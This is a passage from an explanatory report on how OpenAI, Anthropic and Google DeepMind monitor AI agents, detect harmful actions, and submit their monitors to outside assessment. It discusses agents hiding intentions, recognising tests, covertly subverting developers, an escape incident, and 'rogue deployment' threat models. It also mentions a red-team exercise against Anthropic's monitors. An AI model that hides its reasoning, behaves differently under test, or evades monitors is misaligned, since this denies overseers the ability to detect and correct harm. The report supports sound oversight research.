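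NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts already pause a workload automatically. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. That would reduce dependence on working hours, but every unattended false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

For frontier training and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer reads the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. If a high-priority alert then takes up to 15 minutes to reach staff, a person might first learn of a harmful action about 45 minutes after it happened, plus the time the monitor takes to investigate.

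### Safety cases for training runs and workloads

OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning include practices that would support several premises of a monitoring argument. The Indian Express reports that they recommend:

- storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage;
- preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not reward it for hiding its intentions;
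- tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress;
- paging a person on call and automatically pausing a run before it leads to harm.

Tamper-proof transcripts protect the monitor's input and help investigators after an incident. Hidden reasoning would make harm harder to see, and models that recognise tests would make the measured recall less reliable. Paging and automatic pauses support a timely response. But these practices do not provide the last premise, a comparison of the remaining risk with a stated limit.

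The guidelines call for high recall, but readers cannot test this unless a developer also gives a recall figure, the kinds of harm it covers and the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

OpenAI presents full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not anticipate. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. A strict reading would exclude the evaluations in which the July incident began.

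According to Help Net Security, OpenAI later made a broader plan to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. If the company had applied such a rule before July, it would have had to argue that a monitor was reading the cybersecurity evaluations.

The rule's usefulness will depend on what the safety cases must contain. Software can check whether a monitor is connected to a workload, but not whether it recognises the harm that might occur there. The mix of harms differs between categories, so recall measured in one may not apply to another. To show a miss rate below 5% in each of eight categories, a developer would need at least 472 independent harmful test cases (59 per category) and no misses.

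*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, questions whether OpenAI's September proposals would be enough, but describes them as far better than current practice if the company fully implements them. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, and its advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review those decisions. A committee separate from the research team can resist pressure to proceed, but readers outside the company still need the evidence to judge whether a decision was right.

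### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use low-compute probes as a first stage, followed by monitors that need more compute. Both companies use these systems against jailbreaks, to detect people who misuse a model, while OpenAI uses its internal system to detect agents that act against their instructions.

Google DeepMind's research on its Gemini probes includes more figures than OpenAI's October account. It reports a separate miss rate for each kind of attack, so readers can see which kinds a probe misses most often and recalculate its recall for a different mix of attacks. The research does not test whether anyone responds in time, but OpenAI's September incident provides evidence on that for one case.

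These differences make it impossible to rank the two companies' monitors. The 9% miss rate of Google DeepMind's selected probe on short attacks is not comparable with an alert 30 minutes after an escape. A comparison would require running both systems on the same trajectories, with the same definition of harm and the same false alarm rate.

METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks, with Anthropic's help, attacking parts of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. A safety claim can still hold despite weaknesses in a monitor if other evidence also supports it, and Anthropic has said that it intends to keep parallel lines of argument.

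The exercise also produced trajectories containing covert attacks. These could serve as labeled test cases, because the tester knew which actions were attacks. They would show whether the monitor catches a skilled human's attacks, but Anthropic would still have to argue that a misaligned agent would act similarly.

### Outside assessors

Outside tests are most persuasive when the assessors can choose what to examine and publish what they find. The METR and Redwood test of OpenAI's monitoring only partly met these conditions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and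 the assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The assessors did not verify the repairs either. OpenAI first told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR corrected its announcement on 29 October because one repair was still in progress. The published findings are therefore good evidence that there were gaps before 21 July, but they do little to show that the gaps have closed.

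In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for longer assessments inside the company. The newsletter thezvi describes their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
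| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors may have missed | A broader test of the monitors still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

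Two of the four claims Apollo will assess bear directly on monitoring. The first is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, and the second is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The second claim can only be as strong as the search for subversion, because a monitor that misses most subversion would also report almost none.

METR's assessment could provide a rough estimate of the monitor's recall. Its staff will search a training run for misbehaviour, with access to the monitoring records. If they found 20 harmful cases by their own methods and the monitor had flagged 15, its recall on those cases would be 75%. The estimate would be too high if METR's methods tended to find the same obvious cases as the monitor, but it would still test the monitor on cases found without relying on its alarms.

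Critics think the agreements are too narrow. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the assessors cannot see the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide unwelcome information. thezvi accepts part of this criticism, but welcomes the choice of assessors and considers the projects worthwhile.

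The lack of a check on practices matters especially for the response premise. An assessor can test a detector using stored trajectories alone, but to learn whether staff dismiss correct alarms or leave them unread over a weekend, it needs to see records of real alerts and speak to the people who handled them.

Apollo's redaction terms are better than the summer pilot's. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

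### Grades for developers and legal requirements

Other outside work compares whole companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which set out how each company intends to manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. Because the grades are based on commitments, they can show whether a company has promised to measure its safeguards but not whether those safeguards work.

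The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. That ranking does not mean that OpenAI's monitors catch more harm than Anthropic's, because a company could earn a high grade for a thorough test that revealed a poor detector.

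METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to a safety argument. It assesses whether AI agents inside several companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR sorts evidence from its own tests, the companies and public documents into means, motive and opportunity. Monitoring belongs under opportunity because it affects whether an attempt could succeed. Because the categories are separate, a good detector can't substitute for evidence about what the agents can do or are inclined to do.

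Company frameworks increasingly have legal consequences. According to the 2025 study of frameworks, new laws treat them as a way to hold developers to account and build them into reporting requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

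OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document, depends on thresholds set by law for the computing power behind a model. The company's own older policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A monitoring claim made under one framework may therefore concern different models or harms from a claim made under the other. To test such a claim, a regulator needs to know which definition the developer used, how much activity the monitor covered, and how many harmful cases it missed.
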